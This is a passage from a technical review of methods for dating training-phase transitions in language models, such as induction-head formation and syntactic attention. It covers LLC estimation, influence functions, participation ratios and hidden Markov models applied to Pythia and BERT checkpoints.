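It is also unclear how much of the change in these categories is grammatical. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model at first relies mostly on which words commonly follow each other. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is acceptable and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, which favors the unacceptable sentence. They judged qualitatively that this idea fits all 30 of the consistently correct categories they could assess and 12 of 14 consistently wrong ones, but had not yet tested it with a word-pair model. If it is right, a change point in a BLiMP category may mark the learning of word pairs rather than syntactic attention.

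The study compares the dates with general statistics of the attention weights. It doesn't measure UAS or prefix matching, so it doesn't compare the dates with the reference transitions. Measuring UAS at the saved checkpoints would provide a reference to compare them with.

### Word statistics in a character-level model

Researchers can also look for a transition in the text a model generates. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. They report a transition at steps 230 to 250 of 600, although they also call these steps epochs. Around that time, the average length of correct words grew from about 1.5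 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curves showed no visible break.

Their main measure comes from physics. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and calculated the index of dispersion,

D = variance of the counts / mean of the counts.

D is 1 for a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate. For correct words, D began near 1 and ended below it, while for incorrect words it began below 1 and rose towards it. Hong and Hong interpret these changes as a reorganisation in which correct words become regularly spaced.

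A simpler explanation is the growing share of correct words, which produces the same exchange in D without any change in their spacing. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the count of correct words in a window has mean 21*p* and variance 21*p*(1 − *p*), so D, the variance divided by the mean, is 1 − *p*. For incorrect words, D = *p*. As *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.70, D falls from 0.95 to 0.30 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.70 for incorrect ones. A second measure, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, also depends on this share, so its agreement with D is weaker evidence than it seems. The model may still have improved abruptly, but the growth in word length is more direct evidence of that.

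Hong and Hong looked only at generated text and left its link to the model's internals open. They measured neither induction heads nor syntactic attention, so we don't know how well this method locates either transition.

### Thresholds and axes

Hong and Hong chose continuous statistics to answer a 2023 objection from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued, by Hong and Hong's account, that many apparently sudden abilities are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. This choice answers the objection less completely than Hong and Hong suggest, because by default their model always generated the most probable next character. A small change in probabilities can change which character is most probable and alter the text abruptly, so statistics of that text can jump even if the probabilities change smoothly.

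The original objection was about jumps as models get larger, which need not correspond to jumps during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found tasks on which performance jumps with model size but improves gradually over training, with a lot of variation between checkpoints.

There is fairly good evidence that the two reference transitions are not artifacts of thresholded metrics. The prefix-matching and in-context learning scores are continuous, and both jump. BERT's loss also involves no threshold. Chen and colleagues checked the jumps in UAS and BLiMP accuracy with continuous measures, and the jumps remained.

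Logarithmic axes can also make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose an ability approaches its final level exponentially, with a time constant of 1,000 steps. On a linear axis, the curve is steepest at the start and has no initial plateau. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000, the same curve starts flat, rises from 10% to 90% of the way to its final level within about a quarter of the width, and levels off again. Olsson and colleagues used logarithmic axes for most plots of their full-scale models but not for their small models, where the jump is still clear.

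The choice of axis is a particular problem on Pythia, where checkpoint intervals double at first and are then constant. A detector that ignores the step numbers effectively switches from a logarithmic axis to a linear one. Suppose the loss has no transition and falls by the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. It falls by about the same amount between neighbouring checkpoints up to step 2,000, but by only 58% as much between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The slope therefore changes most at step 2,000, which is one checkpoint after the target for induction heads and would count as a hit. A detector for Pythia should use the actual step numbers, and testing it on a smooth curve sampled at the same checkpoints would show whether the schedule alone produces a boundary.

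## How well loss-landscape measures locate induction-head formation

The detectors in the last section used a model's loss or output at each checkpoint. Loss-landscape measures also use the loss at nearby settings of the weights. The idea is that a change in internal structure also changes how much the weights can vary without raising the loss. The main measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In a very small language model, the LLC curve levels off and changes direction around the time induction heads form, but the evidence for Pythia is much weaker.

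### Degeneracy with two weights

A loss landscape is degenerate at a minimum if the weights can move in some directions with little or no change in the loss. Suppose a network has only two weights, and its loss exceeds the minimum by *w*₁² + *w*₂². Any move away from the minimum then raises the loss, so the landscape is not degenerate there. It would be degenerate if the excess were just *w*₁², because the second weight could change without affecting the loss.

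The LLC measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If *V*(ε) is the area where the loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε<sup>λ</sup>,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. For *w*₁² + *w*₂² the region is a disc with area πε, so making ε a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller. For *w*₁² alone it is a strip of width 2√ε, which shrinks only tenfold.

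| Excess loss near the minimum | LLC |
|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 |
| 100*w*₁² + 100*w*₂² | 1 |
| *w*₁² | 1/2 |
| *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ | 1/2 |
| *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ | 1/4 |

A lower LLC means more degeneracy. The first two rows have the same LLC although the second bowl is much steeper, so the LLC doesn't measure curvature. Conversely, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature, doesn't distinguish the last two rows because it is zero at the minimum in both. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the LLC to a count of effective parameters. When the weights contribute separately, each weight with a quadratic effect on the loss adds 1/2 to the LLC, each with a quartic effect adds 1/4, and an unused weight adds nothing.

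### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator that samples weights near a checkpoint *w*\* and measures how much worse they are on average:

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at *w*\*).

Here *n* is the number of data samples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours a low loss. The probability of sampling the weights *w* is proportional to

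exp(−*n*β ℓ(*w*) − (γ/2) ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²),

where ℓ is the loss and γ sets how strongly the sampler stays near the checkpoint. The sampler, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), starts at *w*\*. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards *w*\*, and adds random noise.

The two-weight example shows why this works. Without the pull, sampling with loss *w*₁² + *w*₂² gives each weight a variance of 1/(2*n*β). The average excess loss is then 1/(*n*β), and multiplying by *n*β gives 1, the correct LLC. With loss *w*₁² alone, the same calculation gives 1/2.

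In their language model, Hoogland and colleagues set *n*β to about 22, so an average increase of 0.5 nats gives an estimate of about 11. They ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. Estimating the whole curve took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 6 for training the model, so the method is worth using only if it shows something that the loss curve doesn't.

### From the curve to stages

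The reason to expect stages comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Given *n* samples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

*F* = *n*ℓ + λ log *n*.

Suppose one region has a loss of 2.00 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 1.99 and an LLC of 20. With 1,000 samples, their free energies are about 2,069 and 2,128, so inference favours the simpler region. With 100,000 samples, they are about 200,115 and 199,230, so inference favours the region with the lower loss. The preference switches at about 9,100 samples.

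Training by gradient descent differs from the process the theory describes, and Hoogland and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their method. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual but still separated by brief periods when the LLC levels off. They therefore smooth the LLC curve, compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and place a stage boundary wherever the slope is near zero.

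They acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the choice of a linear or logarithmic axis, and the tolerance for "approximately zero". The axis doesn't matter at a peak or a trough, where the slope is zero either way. But when a rising curve pauses, its slope may never reach zero, and whether it falls below the tolerance then depends on the axis.

### Five stages in a small language model

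Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the kind of model for which Olsson and colleagues had their best causal evidence. It has about 3.4 million parameters, eight heads per layer and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from a filtered version of the Pile. Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and mostly analysed every tenth one. They kept the learning rate constant, so a warm-up can't explain the stages.

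| Stage | Steps | Tokens (billions) | Main change they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0–0.09 | Predictions follow the frequencies of token pairs (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | The model uses position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | Two previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | Two induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
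| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.12 | None identified |

The first boundary is well supported. The model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies near step 900, when the model was only 0.3 nats above the best possible bigram score. Until then, removing the position information barely affected the loss, but afterwards it increased the loss more and more. The model also became much better at completing common three- and four-token sequences than at predicting ordinary text at the same positions.

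The induction circuit is harder to assign to one stage. During LM2, the weights of the future induction heads began to read from the directions that the future previous-token heads write to, before any measurable change in the circuit's output or attention patterns. Previous-token attention then rose over LM3 and LM4, and prefix matching rose during LM4. The date assigned to the circuit therefore depends on which part of it one measures, even with very frequent checkpoints.

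#### Do the boundaries locate the heads?

The boundary at step 8,500, where LM4 begins, is the natural candidate for the onset of induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues report that prefix matching rises during LM4, but don't give a separate onset to compare with the boundary. LM4 takes up 17% of the run, so an onset near its middle would also fit their description. Estimating the onset from the prefix-matching curves would give the boundary's error in steps. That error should be compared with chance, because four boundaries placed at random on a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000 have about a 24% chance of including one within 20% of a given step.

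Their description of the prefix-matching score also likely contains a slip. For a sequence A B … A, they say they measure attention from the second A to the first A. This would identify duplicate-token heads, whereas an induction head attends to B. They place B directly after the first A, which suggests they meant to measure attention to B, and the simultaneous improvement in in-context learning fits this reading. It is still worth checking the code before using the run as a reference.

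The onset is also surprisingly late. With 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts onset at about step 1,400, but LM4 starts at about six times that step. The model has no MLPs and an unusually small vocabulary, and it was trained without warm-up. Any of these might explain the difference.

The LLC seems to provide information that the average loss does not. The boundaries it marks are not clearly visible in the language model's loss curve, and its fall during LM3 comes before a noticeable bump in the loss. But a one-layer model trained for comparison had a similar fall between steps 400 and 900, also followed by a bump. One-layer models of this kind can't form induction heads, so a falling LLC is not specific to induction-head formation.

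Hoogland and colleagues found the stages first and then looked for changes that could explain them. This order makes a match easier to find, especially for a broad change such as learning common sequences. It is less of a concern for induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues had already shown that two-layer models form them and how to measure them. Hoogland and colleagues also left LM5 unexplained, which shows that their approach does not produce a match for every stage.

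The first four stages appeared in all five seeds when the researchers repeated the training. LM5 split further in three of the seeds, but the researchers caution that late estimates are noisy. These repeats are good evidence that the shape of the early LLC curve is reproducible. They would be better evidence about induction heads if they included when prefix matching began in each seed.

### Weights that are not at a minimum

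The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, but a model in the middle of training is usually not at one, so the sampler may reach nearby weights with lower loss. If the checkpoint's loss is 3.00 and the sampled weights have an average loss of 2.98, the estimate is about −0.4, even though a true LLC cannot be negative.

Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) by pulling the sampler strongly towards the checkpoint. They suggest the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a function other than the loss that does have a critical point at the checkpoint, but they leave this an open problem.

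The pull also changes what the estimator measures. For one weight with excess loss *aw*², the contribution should be 1/2 for any positive *a*, but with the pull it becomes

*n*β*a* / (2*n*β*a* + γ).

The paper's text gives γ as 100 for the two-layer model, but a table gives 200. With γ = 100 and *n*β = 22, the contribution is about 0.15 for *a* = 1 and 0.49 for *a* = 100. The estimate therefore depends on curvature even though the true LLC doesn't, so a change in curvature alone could bend the estimated LLC curve.

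Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the Hessian only in a second transformer, which had about 50,000 parameters and learned to predict the values of a random linear function from a few examples. In that model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four LLC boundaries, and they sometimes fell while the LLC rose. The LLC estimator therefore measured more than these two statistics there. The comparison did not test whether this is also true around the formation of induction heads in the language model.

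LM3 is also hard to explain with the theory. In the theory's standard examples, the model moves to regions with a lower loss and a higher LLC, but in LM3 the LLC falls. A lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing. They suggest that interactions between heads may be involved.

### Accuracy on larger networks

Even at a true minimum, the sampler may explore the surrounding region poorly. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested this on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. These networks have degenerate loss landscapes because, for example, doubling one matrix and halving the next leaves the output unchanged. Mathematicians have derived their exact LLCs, so one can calculate the estimator's error.

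Hitchcock and Hoogland built networks with up to about 100 million parameters, placed the weights at a known optimum, and ran five samplers for 50,000 steps each. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs failed numerically at the step sizes where it was most accurate. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, which adapt the step size for each weight, worked over a wider range of settings and were better at ranking networks by their true LLC. For finding stages, correct ranking matters more than an accurate absolute value.

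In networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD was accurate at typical optima but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical optima. A sampler's bias could therefore change during training and distort the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues used plain SGLD, so the LLC's fall in LM3 may look deeper than it is.

These results show that the estimator can work in a space of 100 million dimensions, but not that it works on a language model of that size in the middle of training. Deep linear networks have no attention, and they lack some kinds of degeneracy possible in other networks. Existing proofs that SGLD converges also rely on assumptions that fail for linear networks with more than one layer, so theory doesn't yet explain why the estimates are good.

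#### The LLC of a single head

A structure that involves a few heads may hardly change the LLC of a whole model, so George Wang and colleagues introduced the refined LLC. It measures the degeneracy of one component at a time and can do so on a particular kind of data. For a single attention head, the sampler varies only that head's weights.

Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) for attention heads in a four-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on the Pile. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. No exact LLC is known for this model, so they could not check whether the consistent estimates were also accurate. They compared samplers and did not test how well the curves show when a head forms.

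A detector based on the refined LLC would need a separate estimate for every head at every checkpoint, because different heads act as induction heads at different points in training.

### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities also describe individual components, but they separate the effects of different tokens. A head's susceptibility to a token in a given context measures how the head responds when that example becomes slightly more common in the data. These values form a table with one row per token and one column per head. Principal component analysis of the table can find groups of tokens and heads that vary together.

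*Structural Inference* (2025) applied this analysis to a small attention-only language model. The second component separated repeated token pairs from word endings. Among the heads, it separated the induction circuit (two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token) from the rest. The analysis found this grouping without prefix-matching scores, though the researchers could recognise it because they already knew the circuit.

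Finding a circuit does not show when it formed. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), later work used susceptibilities to follow the induction circuit's development through training, but the results it describes as established come from very small models. One of these developmental studies, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), takes its account of the five stages from Hoogland and colleagues, so its dates do not independently confirm theirs.

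An intervention provides better evidence that susceptibilities are connected to the induction circuit. *Patterning* (2026) reweighted training examples along the second component, which made the circuit form earlier or later in a small language model. Runs like these can also test other detectors. If the LLC boundary near the formation of induction heads moved when the heads formed earlier or later, it would be much harder to attribute the match to another event at about the same time.

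### Bayesian influence on Pythia

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, applied a related method to Pythia. They used the Bayesian influence function, which estimates how giving one example more weight would change the loss on another. For two examples *i* and *j*, it is

influence(*i*, *j*) = −Cov(ℓ<sub>i</sub>, ℓ<sub>j</sub>),

where the covariance is taken over weights sampled near a checkpoint. If the sampled weights that do badly on one repeated phrase also do badly on another, the covariance is positive, and training on one phrase should help with the other.

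Lee and colleagues argue that influence can peak at a transition. Suppose the sampled weights are divided between a phase without induction heads, where two copyable tokens each have a loss of 4, and a phase with them, where each has a loss of 1. If *p* is the share of samples in the second phase, the difference between the phases contributes *p*(1 − *p*) × 3 × 3 to the covariance of the two losses. This contribution is 0.81 when *p* is 0.1 and peaks at 2.25 when *p* is 0.5. It is zero for tokens that induction heads don't affect, so the peak would also indicate what kind of text the transition affects.

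This prediction depends on the sampler visiting both phases. A sampler held close to one checkpoint may stay in one phase, and the influence could then change at a transition without peaking. Lee and colleagues did find influence peaks at transitions in a small linear network that learned a hierarchy of animals and plants. Briefly removing an example from training had the largest effect on another example's loss when the estimated influence between them was strongest.

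#### The public checkpoints

Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes and averaged the influence within and between classes on the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M. Influence among tokens that complete a repeated pair began to change noticeably at step 128, grew until about step 30,000, and then declined.

This doesn't identify when induction heads form. Step 128 is two checkpoints before step 512, the earlier of the two reasonable targets for Pythia, and the peak comes tens of thousands of steps too late. Lee and colleagues write that their timing echoes the results of Tigges and colleagues, but Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads form at about step 1,000 in most models, as did Yin and Steinhardt.

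The early signal may come from ordinary bigrams. A pair such as "of the" counts as a repeated pair if it occurs twice in the context, but a model can predict its second token without using the earlier occurrence. Since models learn common bigrams early, influence among these tokens could rise before any induction head exists. Restricting the class to pairs that are rare in the training text would test this explanation.

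#### A retrained Pythia-14M

Lee and colleagues considered the public checkpoints too far apart to follow the transition, so they trained a new Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They also replaced the natural examples with sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeats the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so bigram statistics couldn't help.

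Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. Influence involving the unrepeated halves, which serve as a useful control, showed no such change. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the jump. This is the closest match between a loss-landscape measure and induction heads in a Pythia model.

However, the influence analysis relied on knowing what to look for, because the researchers chose sequences on which only copying can improve prediction. The loss on the repeated half of each sequence should also drop when the model learns to copy, and measuring it takes far less compute. Influence would be a more useful detector if it revealed the change earlier than that loss, or on text not selected for repetition.

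Lee and colleagues also report that giving repeated patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up induction-head formation much more than doing so earlier. This supports their claim that the same data can matter more at one point in training than at another.

#### What an LLC test on Pythia would need

Hitchcock and Hoogland note that researchers have already used LLC-based methods on language models with up to 100 million parameters, so applying them to the smaller Pythia models is feasible. The spacing of the public checkpoints is a greater obstacle. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so the fall ended at about 1.3 times the step where it began. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 are almost a factor of two apart, so a fall of the same relative length could begin and end between them without producing a visible turn in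 the measured LLC curve.

The retrained Pythia-14M has four checkpoints between those steps. Estimating its LLC with an adaptive sampler, at several strengths of the pull towards the checkpoint, would show whether a boundary appears near the rise in induction scores and whether it persists when the settings change. The LLC should also be compared with the loss on repeated sequences at the same checkpoints, a detector that takes less compute and that the LLC would need to outperform.

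## How well activation and weight statistics locate the transitions

Estimating the LLC takes a lot of compute, but other detectors need only the saved weights or one pass over some text at each checkpoint. They summarise the weights or the model's activations (the vectors it computes as it processes text) in a few numbers, and detect a transition from a change in those numbers. Most of these summaries aren't specific to copying or grammar, so a change that coincides with a transition is evidence only if it wouldn't have happened without the transition. This is hard to establish early in training, when nearly everything about a model is changing.

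### The crowded start of training

In Pythia, several other changes happen within a few checkpoints of when induction heads form. The dates below for UAS and prefix matching come from Aoyama and Wilcox and from Xu, and the rest come from van der Wal and colleagues.

| Change in Pythia | Steps |
|---|---|
| Models begin to learn gender agreement ("herself" or "himself") | 100–1,000 |
| UAS crosses its threshold | 128–256 |
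| Most of the rise in prefix matching | 512–1,000 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions stop looking random | about 1,000 |
| Probes for linguistic information begin to improve | about 1,000 |
| Learning-rate warm-up ends | about 2,000 |

Learning-rate warm-up alone can make a smooth process look abrupt. If the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number, and each update moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate and in roughly the same direction, the distance from the initial weights grows with the square of the step number. The weights then move three times as far between steps 256 and 512 as in the first 256 steps. A statistic that followed this distance would look flat at the early checkpoints and then rise sharply close to when induction heads form.

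Something like this may have happened in PolyPythias. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for linguistic information at each checkpoint and measured the angle between probes from consecutive checkpoints. An angle of 0° means that the relevant directions stayed the same, and 90° means that they changed completely. The angle peaked at around step 2,000 and later fell to about 20°. They note that it roughly follows the learning-rate schedule. The checkpoint spacing could also contribute, because the step number roughly doubles between checkpoints up to step 2,000 and grows by a smaller factor after that. A detector that looked for the largest change in representations would therefore report a boundary near the step when induction heads form, even if the change were unrelated to them.

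### Intrinsic dimension in BERT

Chen and colleagues' BERT models are a cleaner test in this respect, because their warm-up ended 10,000 steps before the steep drop in the loss began. The researchers measured the intrinsic dimension of the models' representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it sits in three-dimensional space.

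Their estimator, called TwoNN, needs only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, *r*₁, and its second-nearest, *r*₂. If the points are spread evenly over a small region with *d* dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The volume of a ball grows with the *d*th power of its radius, so

P(*r*₂/*r*₁ > *x*) = *x*<sup>−d</sup>,

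and the average of ln(*r*₂/*r*₁) is 1/*d*. An average of 0.10 gives a dimension of 10, and an average of 0.05 gives 20. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only about 3.5% farther away than the first, so small errors in the distances matter a great deal. The estimate can also depend on how many points one samples.

Averaged over three seeds, the dimension fell steeply just before the structure onset, rose until the capabilities onset, and then declined for the rest of the run. A detector could place one boundary at the bottom of the dip and another at the following peak. These turning points don't depend on a threshold or on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. The first boundary would match the rise in UAS, one of the closest agreements between a general-purpose statistic and either transition, though its date would be as imprecise as the onsets.

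Chen and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign that syntactic attention is the kind of simple strategy that networks tend to learn before more complicated ones. They describe the subsequent rise as a memorisation phase, in which the model quickly takes in information. The measurement does not establish this interpretation, because TwoNN describes how a set of vectors is arranged, and a network could compute a more complicated function while its vectors occupied fewer dimensions.

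The dip also may not be specific to syntax. The loss and the scores on language-understanding tasks improve sharply at the same time, so the dip could reflect anything that improves as the loss drops. In Pythia-1.4B, Song and colleagues found that a different measure of dimension also falls sharply early in training, recovers, and falls again late. Pythia and BERT differ in training task, attention direction and data, so this pattern may be common in language-model training.

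### The spread of a head's output

A statistic computed for each head separately could be more specific. Xu uses the participation ratio (PR) of a head's output, which measures how many directions that output uses. He runs the model on the artificial AB … A sequences from his induction screen, collects the head's output vector at the second A in each, and stacks the vectors into a matrix. The singular values σ<sub>i</sub> of the matrix measure how far the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these he computes

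*p*<sub>i</sub> = σ<sub>i</sub>² / Σ<sub>j</sub> σ<sub>j</sub>²  and  PR = exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

If the shares *p*<sub>i</sub> are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the PR is 2.83. Four equal shares give exactly 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 1.18. (Many researchers use "participation ratio" for a different formula, 1/Σ*p*<sub>i</sub>², which gives 2.67 in the first case.)

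A head that spreads its attention over hundreds of tokens outputs nearly the same average every time, so its PR is low. Once the head concentrates on a token that differs between sequences, its outputs vary and the PR rises. This happens when an induction head attends to B, but also when a head attends to the current or previous token.

Xu claims that the PR rises at or before the checkpoint where a head passes his threshold for induction. His main example is the strongest induction head in the fully trained Pythia 1B. The steps below are converted from his token counts.

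| Step | PR | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 143,000 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The PR jumps between steps 64 and 256, and selectivity passes the threshold of 50 between steps 512 and 3,000. Xu describes this as a lead of about a factor of 12 in tokens, from 0.54 to 6.3 billion. That figure uses the upper end of each interval, so the actual lead could be anything from a factor of 2 to a factor of 47. The upper part of that range is unlikely, because the strongest head in the model had already reached a selectivity of 125 by step 1,000.

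At step 256, when the PR had risen tenfold, the head's selectivity was 0.2, meaning it attended to B less than to other positions. Its outputs therefore varied for some reason other than induction. The PR then halved by step 512, just as selectivity began to increase. This head seems to have specialised in something else first, or at least to have begun responding to particular tokens. UAS crosses its threshold between steps 128 and 256, so the jump in PR fits the early growth of syntactic or local attention at least as well as induction.

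#### Heads chosen with hindsight

The claim covers ten heads in three models, all of which are induction heads by the end of training. This sample can show how often the PR rises before an induction head forms, but not how often it rises in heads that never become induction heads. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, three of which are in its final circuit. If the PR rose early in 60 heads, including those three, a detector based on it would find every final induction head, but 95% of the heads it flagged would be false positives.

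When Xu ranks heads by their PR summed over training, attention sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers come above the induction heads. He treats the PR as a sign of specialised computation in general and uses attention patterns to identify the kind. The PR rises two to four checkpoints before sinks pass their own threshold, and at the same checkpoint that previous-token heads pass theirs.

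The "at or before" criterion is also easy to meet. Xu doesn't say how high the PR must be to count as elevated. One head in OLMo 1B passes the induction threshold only at the end of training, which leaves trillions of tokens for the PR to rise first. Xu writes that the PR rose at least one checkpoint earlier in all ten heads. But by his figures, at least one OLMo 1B head and one OLMoE head had already passed the threshold at the first public checkpoint, so their earlier PR can't be checked.

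There is some evidence of a real connection, since the PR fell along with selectivity in heads that later lost the induction pattern. As a control, one could compute the PR of all 128 heads at every early Pythia checkpoint and compare the heads that become induction heads within the next few checkpoints with the rest.

### Similarity between checkpoints

Another approach compares a model's activations at different points in training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) needed a few informative checkpoints for tracking individual features through training. They ran every checkpoint on the same sentences testing subject–verb agreement and calculated the cosine similarity between middle-layer activations for each pair of checkpoints. They plotted these similarities next to accuracy on the agreement task and picked the checkpoints where either changed markedly.

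| Model | Chosen checkpoints (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

In Pythia-1B, accuracy rises from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (about steps 64 to 2,000), and the activations stop resembling those of the nearly random early checkpoints. This interval includes the formation of induction heads, the rise in UAS and most of the warm-up, so it is too wide to distinguish them.

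Bayazit and colleagues mark the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens because of a small bend in the curves, which they attribute to agreement with irregular plurals. Agreement across a distracting clause came later, at about 4 billion tokens. The 1-billion-token checkpoint looks more precise because it corresponds to step 512, one of the two reasonable targets for induction heads. But Bayazit and colleagues didn't measure prefix matching, and agreement can improve without induction heads.

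In OLMo-1B, the first chosen checkpoint is also the earliest public one. Accuracy is already above chance there, so we can't tell from the public checkpoints whether it rose abruptly. After 33 billion tokens, accuracy mostly levels off, while the activations keep changing until the end of training. The same happens in BLOOM-1B after 55 billion tokens. A detector based on similarity alone might therefore report late stages in which this ability hardly changes.

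Cosine similarity can also mislead, because language-model vectors often share a large component across tokens. Suppose this component has length 3 and the part specific to each token has length 1, at right angles to it. If training replaced the specific part with an unrelated one, the similarity between the two checkpoints would still be 0.90. If only the shared component rotated, the similarity would fall steeply even though the differences between tokens had not changed. Subtracting the average vector at each checkpoint would remove much of this problem.

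The larger obstacle to scoring this method is that people chose the checkpoints by looking at plots. That is a sensible way to choose where to study features, but a detector needs a fixed rule that someone can also apply to a run without the transition.

### Hidden Markov models of the weights

A hidden Markov model (HMM) does provide such a rule. It assumes that the training run is in one of a few hidden states at each checkpoint, and that the measurements vary randomly around that state's typical values. It also includes the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. Researchers fit the HMM, assign a state to every checkpoint, and treat each change of state as a boundary.

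In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for comparing training runs using a hidden Markov model (HMM). They reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, their variance, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix's singular values. They rescaled each statistic to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the run, then fitted the HMM to the results. They used the fitted HMM to draw a "training map", which shows the model's states and the routes that different seeds take between them.

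#### Choosing the number of states

More states always fit the training data at least as well, so Hu and colleagues held out 20% of the runs and chose the number of states with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of observations and *L* the likelihood of the data. The first term penalises complexity. Suppose there are ten runs with 154 checkpoints each, and every state has its own full covariance matrix for the 14 statistics. A sixth state then adds 130 parameters. It lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least 0.31 per checkpoint on average.

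This penalty prevents wasteful states but doesn't ensure that each state corresponds to a real stage. Each state has fixed typical values, so an HMM can describe a steady drift only by cutting it into pieces. By the same calculation, 14 statistics that drifted together in a straight line, with hardly any noise and no event, would justify three states, and a curved path could justify more.

Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier 40 times and found that its training was smooth and hardly depended on the seed. The HMM still divided the training into a chain of states, and the overall size of the weights increased at every boundary.

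The HMM can also miss an event. In small transformers that grokked modular addition, the entire memorisation phase, in which the training loss dropped to nearly zero, fell inside the HMM's first state. The transitions out of that state were more informative. Runs that generalised soonest went straight to the final state as the size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower runs moved to an intermediate state first, after a fall of 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations.

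#### Five states in fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues fitted HMMs to PolyPythias. They used the same number of states for every model size so that the sizes could be compared, and chose five because it was close to optimal by the BIC for all of them. This choice largely fixed the number of boundaries in advance. The table gives the average steps at which the runs changed state, excluding the two unstable runs of the largest model.

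| Model size | First boundary | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

(The text of the paper places the first boundary at around step 1,000 and the next two before step 10,000, which doesn't fit these numbers.)

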